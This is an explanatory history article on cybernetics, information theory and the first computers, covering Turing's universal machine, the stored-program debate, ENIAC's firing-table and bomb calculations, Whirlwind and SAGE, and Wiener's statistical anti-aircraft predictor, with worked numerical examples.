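# Cybernetics and the early vision of computers as thinking machines

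## What were cybernetics, information theory and the first computers?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth chose the name in 1947, from the Greek word for steersman, and Wiener made it famous with a book in 1948. That year Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded information theory, the mathematics of how much information a source produces and how much a channel such as a telephone line can carry. The first electronic computers were also built in the 1940s, and some of the same people worked on them.

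In January 1945 Wiener called a meeting together with Howard Aiken, who built computers at Harvard, and John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician whose report that year set the pattern for later machines. According to Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley, writing in Communications of the ACM in 2020, the meeting's subjects were communication, computing machines, control devices, statistics and the nervous system. Among the guests was Warren McCulloch, a brain researcher who had described nerve cells as logical switches with the young logician Walter Pitts. Two Englishmen also belong in this history: Alan Turing, a mathematician who in 1936 had given an exact account of what a machine can compute, and Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who wanted to know what kind of machine could adapt to its surroundings as a brain does.

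### People called computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* describes human computers as clerks who calculated by "effective methods", procedures that require no insight from the person following them. Business, government and research employed many thousands of these clerks. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes such a clerk as having a book of rules, an unlimited supply of paper and "no authority to deviate" from the rules in any detail.

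Women did much of this work. In Communications of the ACM, the historian of technology Herbert Bruderer quotes a 1953 British account of how the computing of astronomical data had changed. Elderly Cornish clergymen had once done it by hand with seven-figure logarithms, and made mistakes. Young women with desk calculators had replaced them, and some could not have explained the functions they were computing. In the United States, the Mathematical Tables Project, funded by a government relief agency, still employed more than 300 human computers in 1940. Half of them used paper and pencil, according to The Christian Science Monitor's review of David Alan Grier's history of human computers. They split large calculations into parts, and a supervising computer, the "comparator", checked the results for discrepancies.

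From the 1920s, "computing machine" meant any machine that did a human computer's work. In the late 1940s and early 1950s people shortened this to "computer", at first adding "electronic" or "digital" to avoid confusion. The name came from a job in which employers wanted clerks to follow rules without using their own judgement, so it did not imply that the machines could think.

### Analogue and digital machines

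An analogue machine represents a quantity by a continuous physical magnitude. The differential analyser, which Vannevar Bush built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1931, used the angle through which a shaft had turned. Its central part was a small wheel resting on a spinning disc. The further the wheel sat from the centre of the disc, the faster it turned, so its total rotation gave the running sum of a changing quantity (an integral, in calculus). A skilled mechanic had to use a lead hammer to set the machine up again for every new job.

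A digital machine represents quantities by discrete symbols. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a nineteenth-century design for producing mathematical tables, held each decimal digit as the position of a ten-toothed brass wheel. Both machines were full of wheels, and neither needed electronics to be analogue or digital. They differ in how a position is read. Every angle of Bush's shaft stood for some number, but a Babbage wheel stuck between two teeth did not represent a digit. This also explains why extra precision was harder to achieve in analogue machines. One more digit takes one more wheel in Babbage's design, but in Bush's it takes parts that are ten times as accurate.

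Turing conceded that no machine is strictly digital, since "everything really moves continuously". A light switch, for example, passes through positions between on and off, but people ignore them because nothing depends on them.

### Feedback

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. The heater changes the room's temperature, and the temperature in turn controls the heater, forming a loop. The thermostat can compensate for an open window without being designed to detect one, because it responds to the temperature. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction works against the error. In positive feedback it adds to the error, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the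 sound builds to a howl.

Delay is a problem for feedback. A radiator stays hot after the switch turns it off, so the room warms past 20 degrees. When the switch turns it on again, the radiator takes some minutes to heat up, and the room falls below 20 before it recovers. The temperature keeps swinging around the setting.

Some arithmetic shows that delay alone is enough to cause this. Imagine a controller that can heat or cool by any amount, and that once a minute corrects the whole of the error it has measured. Someone opens a door and the room drops from 20 to 18 degrees. With an up-to-date reading, the next correction adds 2 degrees and the error is gone. With readings that are one minute old, the temperatures run 18, 18, 20, 22, 22, 20, 18 and then repeat for ever, because each correction answers an error that has since changed. If *x* is the distance from the setting and *k* the share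 of the measured error that the controller corrects, the rule is

*x*(next) = *x*(now) − *k* · *x*(a minute ago).

The swings stay the same size at *k* = 1, die away within several minutes at *k* = ½, and grow when *k* is above 1. A controller that receives information late therefore has to correct gently. Wiener, who came to explain purpose through feedback, looked for the same faults in nervous systems.

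### The universal machine

Feedback does not explain calculation, which Turing analyzed by starting from the human computer, a person working with pencil and paper. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he set out to settle a question in logic, whether a mechanical procedure can determine, for any formula, if it is provable. He proved that no procedure can. The proof required an exact definition of a procedure, which he reached by reducing the person's work to a few simple parts.

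In Turing's machine, the clerk's paper becomes a tape divided into squares, each with room for one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and has a finite number of internal conditions, which correspond to the clerk's states of mind. Its current condition and the symbol on the square determine what it does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change to another condition. A table with one line for each case describes the machine completely. Turing's first example has four conditions and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever.

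Next, Turing converted the tables into numbers. One line of the example is the instruction "in condition 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, and go to condition 2". Its code is 313325311, where 31 stands for condition 1, 3 for a blank, 32 for the symbol 0, 5 for a move to the right and 311 for condition 2. With a 7 marking the end of each line, the whole machine becomes a single 47-digit number.

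A machine's description is now a string of symbols, so another machine can work on it. The universal machine takes any other machine's description on its tape, finds the line that applies, carries it out and looks for the next. Given the 47-digit number, suitably written out, it prints 0 and 1 alternately, and given a different description it does something else. In 1950 Turing pointed out that, apart from questions of speed, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new calculation. One digital computer with enough storage can do them all, if somebody writes the instructions.

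### The stored program

The engineers who built ENIAC, an electronic computer finished at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945, faced the same problem, because its operators had to reconnect cables and reset switches to give it a new task. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) describes how J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's two chief designers, explained the remedy to a summer school in 1946. ENIAC used about 11,000 of its nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes for a writable memory of only 200 decimal digits. Eckert estimated that its cables, switches and tables held the equivalent of about 7,000 more. He had since invented a much cheaper memory, the mercury delay line, which keeps digits circulating as pulses of sound in a tube of mercury. With this memory, there was no longer a reason to store instructions separately. The next machine, EDVAC, would have "no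 cords, no plugs, and few switches".

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same kind of memory as its data. In Turing's example, each position in the memory has a number and holds ten digits. The instruction 6809430217 makes the machine add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and leave the result in 4302; the final 17 is the code for that operation. A control unit normally takes the instructions in order, but some instructions make it jump, for instance to the instruction in position 6707 if position 4505 contains 0. Jumps let the machine repeat a few instructions until some condition holds. Since each instruction is itself a ten-digit number, a program can also change its own instructions as it runs.

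The Manchester "Baby", a small test machine, ran a stored program of seventeen instructions on 21 June 1948. EDSAC at Cambridge, which did useful scientific work for years, followed on 6 May 1949. Haigh and colleagues point out that ENIAC, converted in early 1948, was running programs in the new style before the Baby, though from a memory that it could read but not write. The phrase "stored program" came later than the idea, and the earliest use they could find is from 1949 at IBM, where a team needed to distinguish a program in electronic memory from one wired on a plugboard. Von Neumann's report on EDVAC does not contain the word "program".

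### Did one lead to the other?

Historians disagree about how much Turing's universal machine influenced the stored-program computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Turing with inventing the principle of the modern computer in a 1936 paper. It cites a letter from the physicist Stanley Frankel, who remembered von Neumann urging him to read the paper in about 1943 or 1944 and giving Turing credit for the fundamental conception. The paper was also required reading on von Neumann's computer project at Princeton after the war.

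Haigh argued the opposite in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014). If Turing had never written his 1936 paper, von Neumann's report would have been the same, except possibly for the notation. Machines that took their orders from a tape already existed, and von Neumann knew them. EDVAC's new feature was a large memory with numbered positions, which Turing's imaginary machine lacked. Corry (2017), in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, adds that the "computers" in the 1936 paper are people and that its machines are pure mathematics, with no sign that Turing planned to build one.

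Then Priestley found the text of three lectures that von Neumann wrote in 1945, probably in the summer or autumn. They clearly explain the universal machine, so von Neumann certainly knew of it around the time of the EDVAC design. Haigh and Priestley still think he used it as a model of what is computable, not as a guide to design. He remarked in one lecture that the comparison with real machines fails, because "one cannot wait for the machine to go all eternity for his answer". Edgar Daylight, a historian whose work the sceptics cite, does not accept their reading. In the same lecture, von Neumann introduces Turing's machine as one of two systems of logic "which could be used in building a computing machine".

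Frankel wrote his letter long after the events, so it is weak evidence on its own. Eckert's reasons, recorded in 1946, are enough to explain the design. An influence on von Neumann is still possible, since he may have had more than one reason. The link looks firmer for Turing's own computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). In a note apparently from 1945, Turing explained that the 1936 arrangement was impractical because reaching a symbol far along a tape takes too long. Corry takes the note as a sign of distance between the two designs, but it also shows that Turing was comparing the new machine with the old one.

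Turing's paper was about the limits of mathematical proof, and Eckert wanted to get rid of the cables. Whichever side is right about the origin, the idea did not begin as a plan for a thinking machine.

### A timeline, 1936 to 1956

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1936 | Turing describes the universal machine |
| 1941 | Konrad Zuse's Z3, a programmable computer made of relays, works in Berlin |
| 1943 | McCulloch and Pitts publish their logical account of nerve cells |
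| 1944 | British codebreakers begin to use Colossus, the first fully working electronic digital computer |
| 1945 | Von Neumann's EDVAC report circulates; ENIAC runs its first problem |
| 1946 | The Macy conferences begin, bringing mathematicians together with brain researchers and social scientists |
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* and Shannon his theory of communication; the Manchester Baby runs |
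| 1949 | EDSAC starts work at Cambridge |
| 1950 | Turing asks in print whether machines can think |
| 1951 | Manchester University receives the first Ferranti Mark I, a computer on commercial sale |
| 1952 | Christopher Strachey's program plays a complete game of draughts; Ashby publishes *Design for a Brain* |
| 1953 | The last Macy conference takes place |
| 1956 | A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launches artificial intelligence as a separate field |

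### The claim that computing narrowed

While designing the ACE, Turing spoke of "building a brain", and he wrote in a letter that he was more interested in models of the brain's action than in practical computing. His remarks partly support a common account of these years, in which computing began with machine intelligence as its aim, and the aim later narrowed until the computer was a personal tool for writing, calculating and drawing. But this account can blur the differences between what the founders hoped, what their sponsors paid for, and what the public heard.

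Even within a single project, researchers and the institutions that funded them could have different aims. The National Physical Laboratory, which employed Turing to design the ACE, wanted a computer for scientific work. The United States Army paid for ENIAC to calculate tables for aiming artillery. At the Naval Ordnance Laboratory, the young mathematician Calvin Mooers heard von Neumann talk about Turing and Pitts in October 1945, and by the following March he was sketching a "thinking machine". Soon afterwards, according to Haigh and Priestley, Mooers's superior ordered him to work on more useful matters.

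The public heard more about computers being like brains than about their use in calculating gunnery tables. Wiener's book spread the comparison between organisms and machines through newspapers and magazines. By 1950, Turing could assume readers knew of the current interest in "thinking machines", which he attributed to the electronic computer.

An aim can narrow only if somebody first held a broader one, and the evidence for that differs for each of these groups. An army that ordered firing tables had no wider ambition to give up. Turing had one, but the ACE design also led to the Bendix G15. Its makers sold over 400, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it arguably the first personal computer.

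## What were the first computers built to do?

Governments paid for most of the first electronic computers, usually because they had more arithmetic than their clerks could finish. The United States Navy instead wanted a flight simulator that would respond to a pilot at once, and the machine from that project later became central to American air defence.

### Codebreaking

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Britain's Government Code and Cypher School at Bletchley Park tried to read messages that the German army command sent by teleprinter, in a cipher the British called Tunny. They first broke Tunny in April 1942. To read each message, they had to work out how the sender had set the cipher machine's wheels, which took a great deal of counting and comparing. In November 1942 Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, proposed using electronic equipment to do the counting. The first machine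 built to his specification, known as Heath Robinson, was slow, and its paper tapes kept breaking. Thomas Flowers, a Post Office engineer, recommended an all-electronic machine, and when he got no official encouragement, he built Colossus on his own initiative.

Codebreakers used Colossus from February 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and had ten of the machines running round the clock by the end of the war. Colossus did only counting and simple logic, and operators had to rewire it for each new task. The Official Secrets Act kept everyone who knew about it quiet until the 1970s, so ENIAC, not Colossus, influenced what the public of the 1940s thought computers were for.

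### Firing tables

A firing table was a small booklet attached to a gun. A soldier used it to find the right angle for a given distance, allowing for wind, temperature and the type of ground under the gun, as the University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* explains. Every combination of weapon and ammunition needed its own table, according to U.S. Army Ordnance's *The ENIAC* (1961). Moye (1996) reports in *ENIAC* that the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory faced demand for about six new tables a day during the war. Without the tables, finished guns could pile up at the depots, the War Department (1946) said in its press release on ENIAC.

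To make a table, the laboratory had to compute many trajectories. No simple formula gives the path of a shell, because air drag depends on the shell's speed and keeps changing it. The solution is to divide the flight into short steps. Suppose a shell is moving forward at 400 metres a second and upward at 300, and drag is reducing both speeds at a rate of 4 per cent a second. In the first tenth of a second, the shell travels 40 metres forward and 30 metres up. Drag reduces the forward speed by 1.6 metres a second and the upward speed by 1.2, and gravity reduces the upward speed by about another 1.0. The next step starts with speeds of 398.4 and 297.8 and a new value for the drag. A flight of 60 seconds needs 600 of these steps. Human computers used more refined rules, but they also started each step from the result of the one before.

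*The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) gives the time each method took to calculate one 60-second trajectory. The last column below shows these times multiplied by 1,000, a round number chosen only for illustration.

| Method | One trajectory | 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person with a desk calculator | 20 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Differential analyser | 15 minutes | 250 hours |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes |

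ENIAC was thus 30 times as fast as the analyser and 2,400 times as fast as the person, who would need almost ten years of 40-hour weeks to calculate the thousand trajectories. (The University of Pennsylvania gives 12 hours for the hand calculation, which would make ENIAC 1,440 times as fast.) Time's *Eniac* reported that at the public demonstration in 1946, the inventors had the machine compute a trajectory in less time than the shell would take to reach its target.

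These times exclude preparation. Weik adds that in the early years the staff needed weeks to set up and check a new problem on ENIAC. The machine was best suited to repeating the same calculation with slightly different numbers, as a firing table requires.

### The first problem was a bomb

The engineers finished assembling ENIAC in autumn 1945, too late to help with the wartime tables. Its first real problem came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the atomic bomb. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, identifies the problem as a greatly simplified model of how a fusion weapon, or hydrogen bomb, might ignite. Two Los Alamos physicists, Nicholas Metropolis and Stanley Frankel, learned to program the machine, and a team of women set its switches. According to Moye, the Army had chosen six of its women computers as ENIAC's first programmers and told them that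 only men could hold professional ratings. The Army gave many of them a professional rating in November 1946.

The War Department told the public how quickly ENIAC solved its first problem, but not what the problem was. It would have taken a trained human computer 100 years. ENIAC took two weeks, of which only two hours were electronic computing. The staff spent the rest of the time reviewing results and details of operation.

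In the spring of 1948 ENIAC simulated the chain reaction in a fission bomb, using a method that its inventors named Monte Carlo, after the casino. Physicists knew the chance that a neutron would hit a nucleus in the next instant, but they could not combine the endless possible sequences of such events into one equation. Von Neumann's plan of 1947 was to follow individual neutrons instead. Each punched card held the state of one neutron. ENIAC read the card and used a random number to determine how far the neutron would travel before a collision. It used another to determine whether the nucleus would absorb the neutron, deflect it, or split and release up to four new ones. ENIAC then punched the results onto new cards, which the operators fed back in for the next round. If the number of neutrons grew from round to round, the simulated bomb was exploding. Klara von Neumann, whose formal training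 in mathematics had ended at an English boarding school, did most of the diagramming and coding.

Such results mattered a great deal to the sponsors. Haigh and colleagues cite an estimate that the Hiroshima bomb split only about 1 per cent of its 141 pounds of enriched uranium, so designers had much to improve, and they could run simulations without using up uranium. None of this required the machine to think. The War Department said in its release that ENIAC could carry out many "logical" operations but "cannot do creative thinking".

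### Equations that needed a memory

The Army also paid for EDVAC, ENIAC's successor. At the start of *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, von Neumann (1945) explains that such a machine is meant to carry out instructions for long calculations. His example is the numerical solution of "a non-linear partial differential equation" with two or three independent variables.

A partial differential equation relates how a quantity changes over time to how it varies from place to place. In the blast from an explosion, for instance, the pressure at each point depends on the pressure at nearby points a moment earlier. "Non-linear" means that two small solutions do not add up to a larger one, which rules out the usual method of building a hard answer from easy ones. Mathematicians instead solve the equation numerically. They pick a set of points in space, write down the pressure at each, and work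 out the pressures a moment later, then a moment after that. Von Neumann knew such problems well from his work in 1944 on the shock waves inside exploding nuclear weapons.

The example also explains much of the design. To compute the results for one moment, the machine must have stored the results for the previous moment at every point. A line of 100 points requires 100 stored numbers for the pressure alone, and ENIAC could hold twenty. Four of the eight uses that von Neumann listed for a large memory concern differential equations. The others include storing the instructions, keeping tables of functions, and sorting. He described the machine's parts in words borrowed from the study of nerve cells, but he intended it mostly for mathematical physics.

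EDVAC was a disappointment. Moye reports that it did not run its first application program until October 1951, and quotes an observer who remembered it "was always threatening to work". By then von Neumann was building a different computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, with money from the Office of Naval Research and other agencies. Its first jobs again included hydrogen-bomb calculations. The Nuclear Museum describes sixty days of continuous processing in the summer of 1951, shared among several machines, including the one at Princeton.

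The other early use was weather forecasting, which von Neumann's group had already tried on ENIAC in 1950. Blast waves and weather both involve moving fluids, and similar equations describe them. Military sponsors also had their own reasons to pay for forecasts, and in 1946 the War Department predicted that computers would give the weather at any spot in a region almost instantly.

Von Neumann's group published the Princeton design, and many others copied it. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) lists versions at Los Alamos, two other Atomic Energy Commission laboratories, and RAND, a research institute that then worked only for the Air Force.

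### Laboratories, a census and a chain of tea shops

Britain's National Physical Laboratory made slow progress on the ACE, its computer for scientific work. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, thought in 1946 that one machine might well be enough for the whole country. Turing left in 1948, and a friend remembered him as "very fed up". A smaller Pilot Model ran its first program in May 1950 and was for some time the fastest computer in the world.

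Maurice Wilkes built EDSAC at Cambridge for the university's scientists to use on their own problems. Its first program, in May 1949, printed a table of squares. J. Lyons and Company, a catering firm with bakeries and a chain of tea shops, helped fund the project and then based its own machine, LEO (Lyons Electronic Office), on EDSAC. Among these early computers, LEO is the clearest example of a machine that a private company paid for and used for its own business. LEO began its bookkeeping work in 1951 by calculating the value of the bakeries' weekly output, and Lyons later used it for payroll as well.

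Eckert and John Mauchly, ENIAC's other chief designer, left the university to start a company, which produced UNIVAC, the first computer on commercial sale in the United States. According to the National Research Council's history, two of the first three UNIVACs were ordered for the Air Materiel Command, the Air Force's supply organisation. The other was for the Census Bureau, which used UNIVAC on the 1950 returns, and people remember it as the census machine. When delivery slipped, the National Bureau of Standards, which had placed the orders, built its own computer, SEAC, also for the Air Force.

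### From flight simulator to air defence

All these machines could run slowly and still be useful. A firing table is just as good if it is finished a day later, and a late payroll is only a nuisance. But a flight simulator has to respond to the pilot's controls as quickly as an aircraft would. Engineers call this real-time computing, where a late answer counts as a wrong one.

In 1944 the Navy was using a separate computer to simulate each new aircraft design, and it asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for one that could simulate any design. Jay Forrester, who led the computer work, soon decided that an analogue machine would be too slow. After learning about ENIAC, he switched to a digital one by early 1946. He also changed the goal of the project, which became known as Whirlwind, to building a general-purpose computer fast enough for many kinds of control, including flight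 simulation.

Whirlwind's costs grew as the project became more ambitious. Forrester had planned to spend $875,000 over two years. By March 1946 the estimate for the computer alone was $1.9 million, and by 1947 it was almost $3 million. According to the National Research Council, Whirlwind took up nearly 65 per cent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget in 1949. The Navy planned to cut the project's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000.

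In September 1948 the president of MIT asked for an estimate of what computers could do for the armed services. Forrester, Boyd and colleagues (1948) replied nine days later with *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers*. They proposed fifteen years of development at a cost of $2 billion, and warned that the figures were meant more to indicate scale than to set a budget. Their main example was defence against supersonic missiles. The machine would collect radar reports from many places, compare them with earlier ones, tell missiles from aircraft and predict where each missile would land. It would identify the most dangerous ones and, where there was no time for a person to intervene, choose a launching site and fire. They added that the computer was fast but, "despite its popular reputation", did not have "human thinking intelligence".

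The Air Force rescued Whirlwind after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, because American planners needed a way to track bombers across a continent and Whirlwind was the computer closest to being able to do it. Forrester's team connected it to an experimental radar network on Cape Cod. In August 1953, the team gave Whirlwind a new, far more reliable memory made of tiny magnetic rings. Formal trials began that October, with flight tests two afternoons a week, according to MITRE, a research organisation that grew out of the project.

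The full system was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015) describes 24 direction centres across the country, each with two enormous computers that ran close to half a million lines of code and took in signals from hundreds of radars. Rozee gives an estimated cost of $10 billion. SAGE used feedback, as a thermostat does. Radar measured the positions of a bomber and the fighter sent to meet it, the computer worked out a new course for the fighter, and the next radar sweep showed the result. The system was only semi-automatic, and *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) describes its computers as assisting human operators. The operators worked at screens, which later mattered to interactive computing.

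### Did mathematicians want rational machines?

In *The Irrational Decision* (March 2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Benjamin Recht gives a different account of what computers were meant to do in the 1940s. According to UChicago CS's summary for a talk Recht gave in May 2026, the mathematicians and engineers of that decade set out to design machines that could make critical decisions under uncertainty. The book's description, which appears in The Living Library, makes the stronger claim that the mathematicians wanted computers that could act as "ideal rational agents". On this account, they settled on a narrow definition of rationality, in which every decision is a calculation of statistical risk, and people later came to apply that definition to themselves.

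The contracts for the machines offer little support for this view. A gunner used a firing table to find the angle for hitting a target that somebody else had already chosen. Monte Carlo calculations involved chance, but the uncertainty was in how neutrons behaved. The computer estimated how a bomb would behave, and people then decided what to do about it. Even von Neumann, who had published the founding book of game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, gave a differential equation the next year as an example of what a computer should solve.

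Recht's case is stronger for missile defence and planning. Forrester's missile defence system would have ranked threats and fired without waiting for a person, which is a critical decision under uncertainty. But the idea came in 1948 from engineers who already had a computer project and were looking for uses for it. In planning, George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the Air Force, had invented a procedure for linear programming, which finds the best way to divide limited resources when costs and needs add up in simple proportion. A standard test was to find the cheapest diet that met a list of nutritional requirements. In a review of Recht's book, Kun (2026) retells how human computers spent 120 person-days solving such a problem by hand, and how that figure helped make the case for funding digital computers. Here the wish for better decisions did help attract money from the Air Force,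 which also ordered SEAC and two of the first three UNIVACs.

Kun complains that computing is incidental to the book, since nearly all of Recht's examples of failure could have happened with pencil and paper. That may be unfair to a book about ideas. In *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, a much warmer review on Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell takes the book's subject to be a family of mathematical methods and how they came to look like a way to organise society. On that reading the thesis is plausible, and the contracts do little to undermine it, but it is wrong as an explanation of why anyone built ENIAC or EDSAC.

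### Where the money went

The National Research Council estimates that the American government supplied roughly three-quarters of the money in the country's computer field between 1945 and 1960, mostly because of the Cold War. Federal contracts paid for more than half of even IBM's research and development in the 1950s. IBM named its first large electronic computer the Defense Calculator and built it partly on the assurance that two weapons laboratories would each buy one. In Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026), the Harvard historian Matthew Hersch says that without American government support the digital electronic computer "would not exist". The British built Colossus for themselves, which is a good reason to doubt his claim, although Colossus was also a government project.

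Up to 1950, nearly all spending on computers went on calculation, if codebreaking and record-keeping count as calculation. This estimate is rough because nobody kept separate accounts for calculation, control and machine intelligence. The American government was then spending $15 million to $20 million a year on computing. Whirlwind, the one large project aimed at control, had a budget of about $1.15 million a year, or 6 to 8 per cent of that spending.

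SAGE reversed the proportions. It cost an estimated $10 billion, about 20,000 times the $486,804 that the Army paid for ENIAC, without adjusting for inflation. The comparison somewhat overstates spending on computers for control, because SAGE was a whole defence system, and Forrester's team had warned in 1948 that computers would be only a small part of the cost of such systems. But if even a twentieth of the money went on computers, that would be $500 million, or at least 25 years of government spending on computers at the 1950 rate.

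None of these sponsors gave machine intelligence as a reason for ordering a computer. Researchers interested in it used machines intended for other work. Strachey wrote his draughts program for the Ferranti computer at Manchester. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran the first computer simulations of neural networks at the MIT laboratory that was developing SAGE, on a machine the laboratory had built to test Whirlwind's new memory.

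## How did anti-aircraft fire lead Wiener to cybernetics?

Cybernetics also began with a military contract. In 1940 Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at MIT, wrote to offer his services for the war to Vannevar Bush, who had built the differential analyser and now directed American military research. Bush set aside Wiener's proposal for a digital computer, but the National Defense Research Committee, which Bush had founded that year, paid Wiener to study how to predict the path of an aircraft. That project led him to compare machines with nervous systems.

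### The computer that Bush set aside

Wiener's memorandum of September 1940 was about partial differential equations, the kind of problem that von Neumann later gave as his example for EDVAC. Bush's analyser was good at simpler equations, in which everything depends on one variable, such as time. For the harder ones, Wiener suggested going through the points of a region one after another, as a television scans a picture. This takes a vast number of small operations, so each must be very fast and very accurate. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, listed the requirements that followed:

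1. The machine should add and multiply with digits, not by measuring.
2. It should use electronic tubes, because gears and relays are slower.
3. It should probably count in twos instead of tens.
4. It should carry out the whole sequence of operations, including any logical decisions, without human help.
5. It should have a memory that can quickly record data, read them, erase them and take new ones.

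Wiener thought that each new computer of the 1940s came closer to this list, though he rightly did not claim sole credit for it. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering, reports that Bush himself had circulated plans for an electronic arithmetic machine in 1937 and 1938. George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories demonstrated a binary calculator made of telephone relays in the same month as Wiener's memorandum. The list also falls short of describing a stored-program computer, since Wiener asked for a memory to hold data but did not mention storing instructions in it.

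The memorandum was a plan for solving equations. Wiener added only in 1948, looking back, that its five ideas were also of interest for the study of the nervous system.

### Where the aircraft will be

According to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), an anti-aircraft shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach its target, and in that time the aircraft might travel two miles. The gunner therefore had to aim ahead of the aircraft. Armies already had mechanical predictors to help with this. The simplest method assumed that the aircraft would keep flying straight at the same speed. Wiener saw the merit of this assumption, since a pilot who weaves takes longer to finish the mission and stays in danger longer. But once the first shell has burst, the pilot will probably start to dodge.

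Even a gentle turn can make a shell miss. An aircraft that accelerates sideways at 1 metre per second per second, about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, will be roughly ½*t*² metres from its original straight path after *t* seconds. That is half a metre after one second, 50 metres after ten and 200 metres after twenty. Mindell notes that a shell was worthless unless it burst within about ten metres of the aircraft.

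However, the pilot's choice of path is limited. A very sharp turn would make the pilot black out or break up the aircraft. Moving the controls changes the acceleration first, then the velocity, and only later the position. Wiener also expected a pilot under fire to fall back on trained habits. Julian Bigelow, the engineer he hired for the project and a pilot himself, advised him on this. If the possible paths were neither straight nor completely random, a machine might be able to use the aircraft's recent path to predict something about its next few seconds.

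Their first design worked well on smooth curves, but a sharp corner in the track made it oscillate violently. Sensitive predictors have this kind of trouble because they magnify measurement errors. If each reading of the aircraft's position may be off by 5 metres, a speed calculated from two readings a second apart may be off by 10 metres a second, and a forecast for 20 seconds ahead by about 200 metres. Averaging over more readings reduces the error, but then the machine responds slowly to a real turn. Wiener decided that a better circuit would not remove this conflict, and he and Bigelow turned to statistics.

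### The forecast with the smallest error

Wiener stopped looking for a forecast that would be exactly right and asked which one would be least wrong on average. Let *x* be the quantity to forecast, measured from its average value. A linear filter multiplies each past value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

forecast = *a*₀ · *x*(now) + *a*₁ · *x*(one step ago) + *a*₂ · *x*(two steps ago) + …

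The best weights minimize the mean squared error. Squaring prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. It also makes the average depend only on the size of the variations and on how strongly values at different times are correlated, so anyone who knows these statistics can work out the weights in advance.

For example, suppose that *x* has a variance of 1 and that neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation falls geometrically, to 0.81 for values two steps apart, 0.729 for three, and so on. If the forecast for the next step is *a* times the present value, its mean squared error is

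1 − 2 · 0.9 · *a* + *a*².

This is smallest at *a* = 0.9, where it equals 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The best forecast is 0.9 times the present value, and 19 per cent of the variance remains as error. Older values cannot improve the forecast. Its error is uncorrelated with the value one step before the present, because 0.81 − 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.

For a forecast *h* steps ahead, the best multiplier is 0.9 to the power *h*, and the remaining error is 1 minus the square of that multiplier. The last column of the table gives the error from assuming that nothing will change.

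| Steps ahead | Best multiplier | Variance left as error | Error if "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 19% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 65% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 88% | 130% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 99% | 176% |

One step ahead, a prediction that uses the statistics is only slightly better than assuming no change. Ten steps ahead, assuming no change is worse than always guessing the average. The best filter is never worse than guessing the average, but twenty steps ahead it is barely more accurate.

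Wiener's real problem was harder because time is continuous and the readings contain tracking errors as well as the aircraft's motion. He solved it with the calculus of variations, a branch of mathematics for finding the curve or function that makes some quantity as small as possible. The solution gives the best filter for separating a signal from noise, provided the statistics of both are known. Wiener acknowledged that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had already published related work. Engineers called Wiener's secret report of February 1942 the "Yellow Peril", after its yellow cover and difficult mathematics.

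### "A useful miracle or a useless miracle"

Wiener and Bigelow built an electrical version of the predictor and demonstrated it to members of the committee in July 1942. Stibitz, by then supervising the project, later recalled feeling that it was reading his mind. When it predicted one second ahead, he found its behaviour "positively uncanny". Warren Weaver, the mathematician in charge of the committee's research on gun control, threatened to bring a saw next time and cut through the table legs to look for hidden wires. But he also wondered whether the predictor was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

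Wiener's machine did not predict far enough ahead. According to Malapi-Nelson, it ran four or five times faster than real flight, so a one-second lead would equal four or five seconds in the air. The Harvard historian Peter Galison gives a lower figure in a magazine interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). He says Wiener never got the machine to work more than a couple of seconds ahead, and that even ten seconds was too far.

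The machine also competed with a much simpler predictor designed by Hendrik Bode at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Bode's predictor used the target's angles and distances, updated its calculation every ten seconds and needed no statistics. Wiener and Bigelow compared the two using second-by-second recordings of real aircraft positions, made at a proving ground in North Carolina. Malapi-Nelson reports that Wiener's predictor was barely better than Bode's on flight 303 and slightly worse on flight 304.

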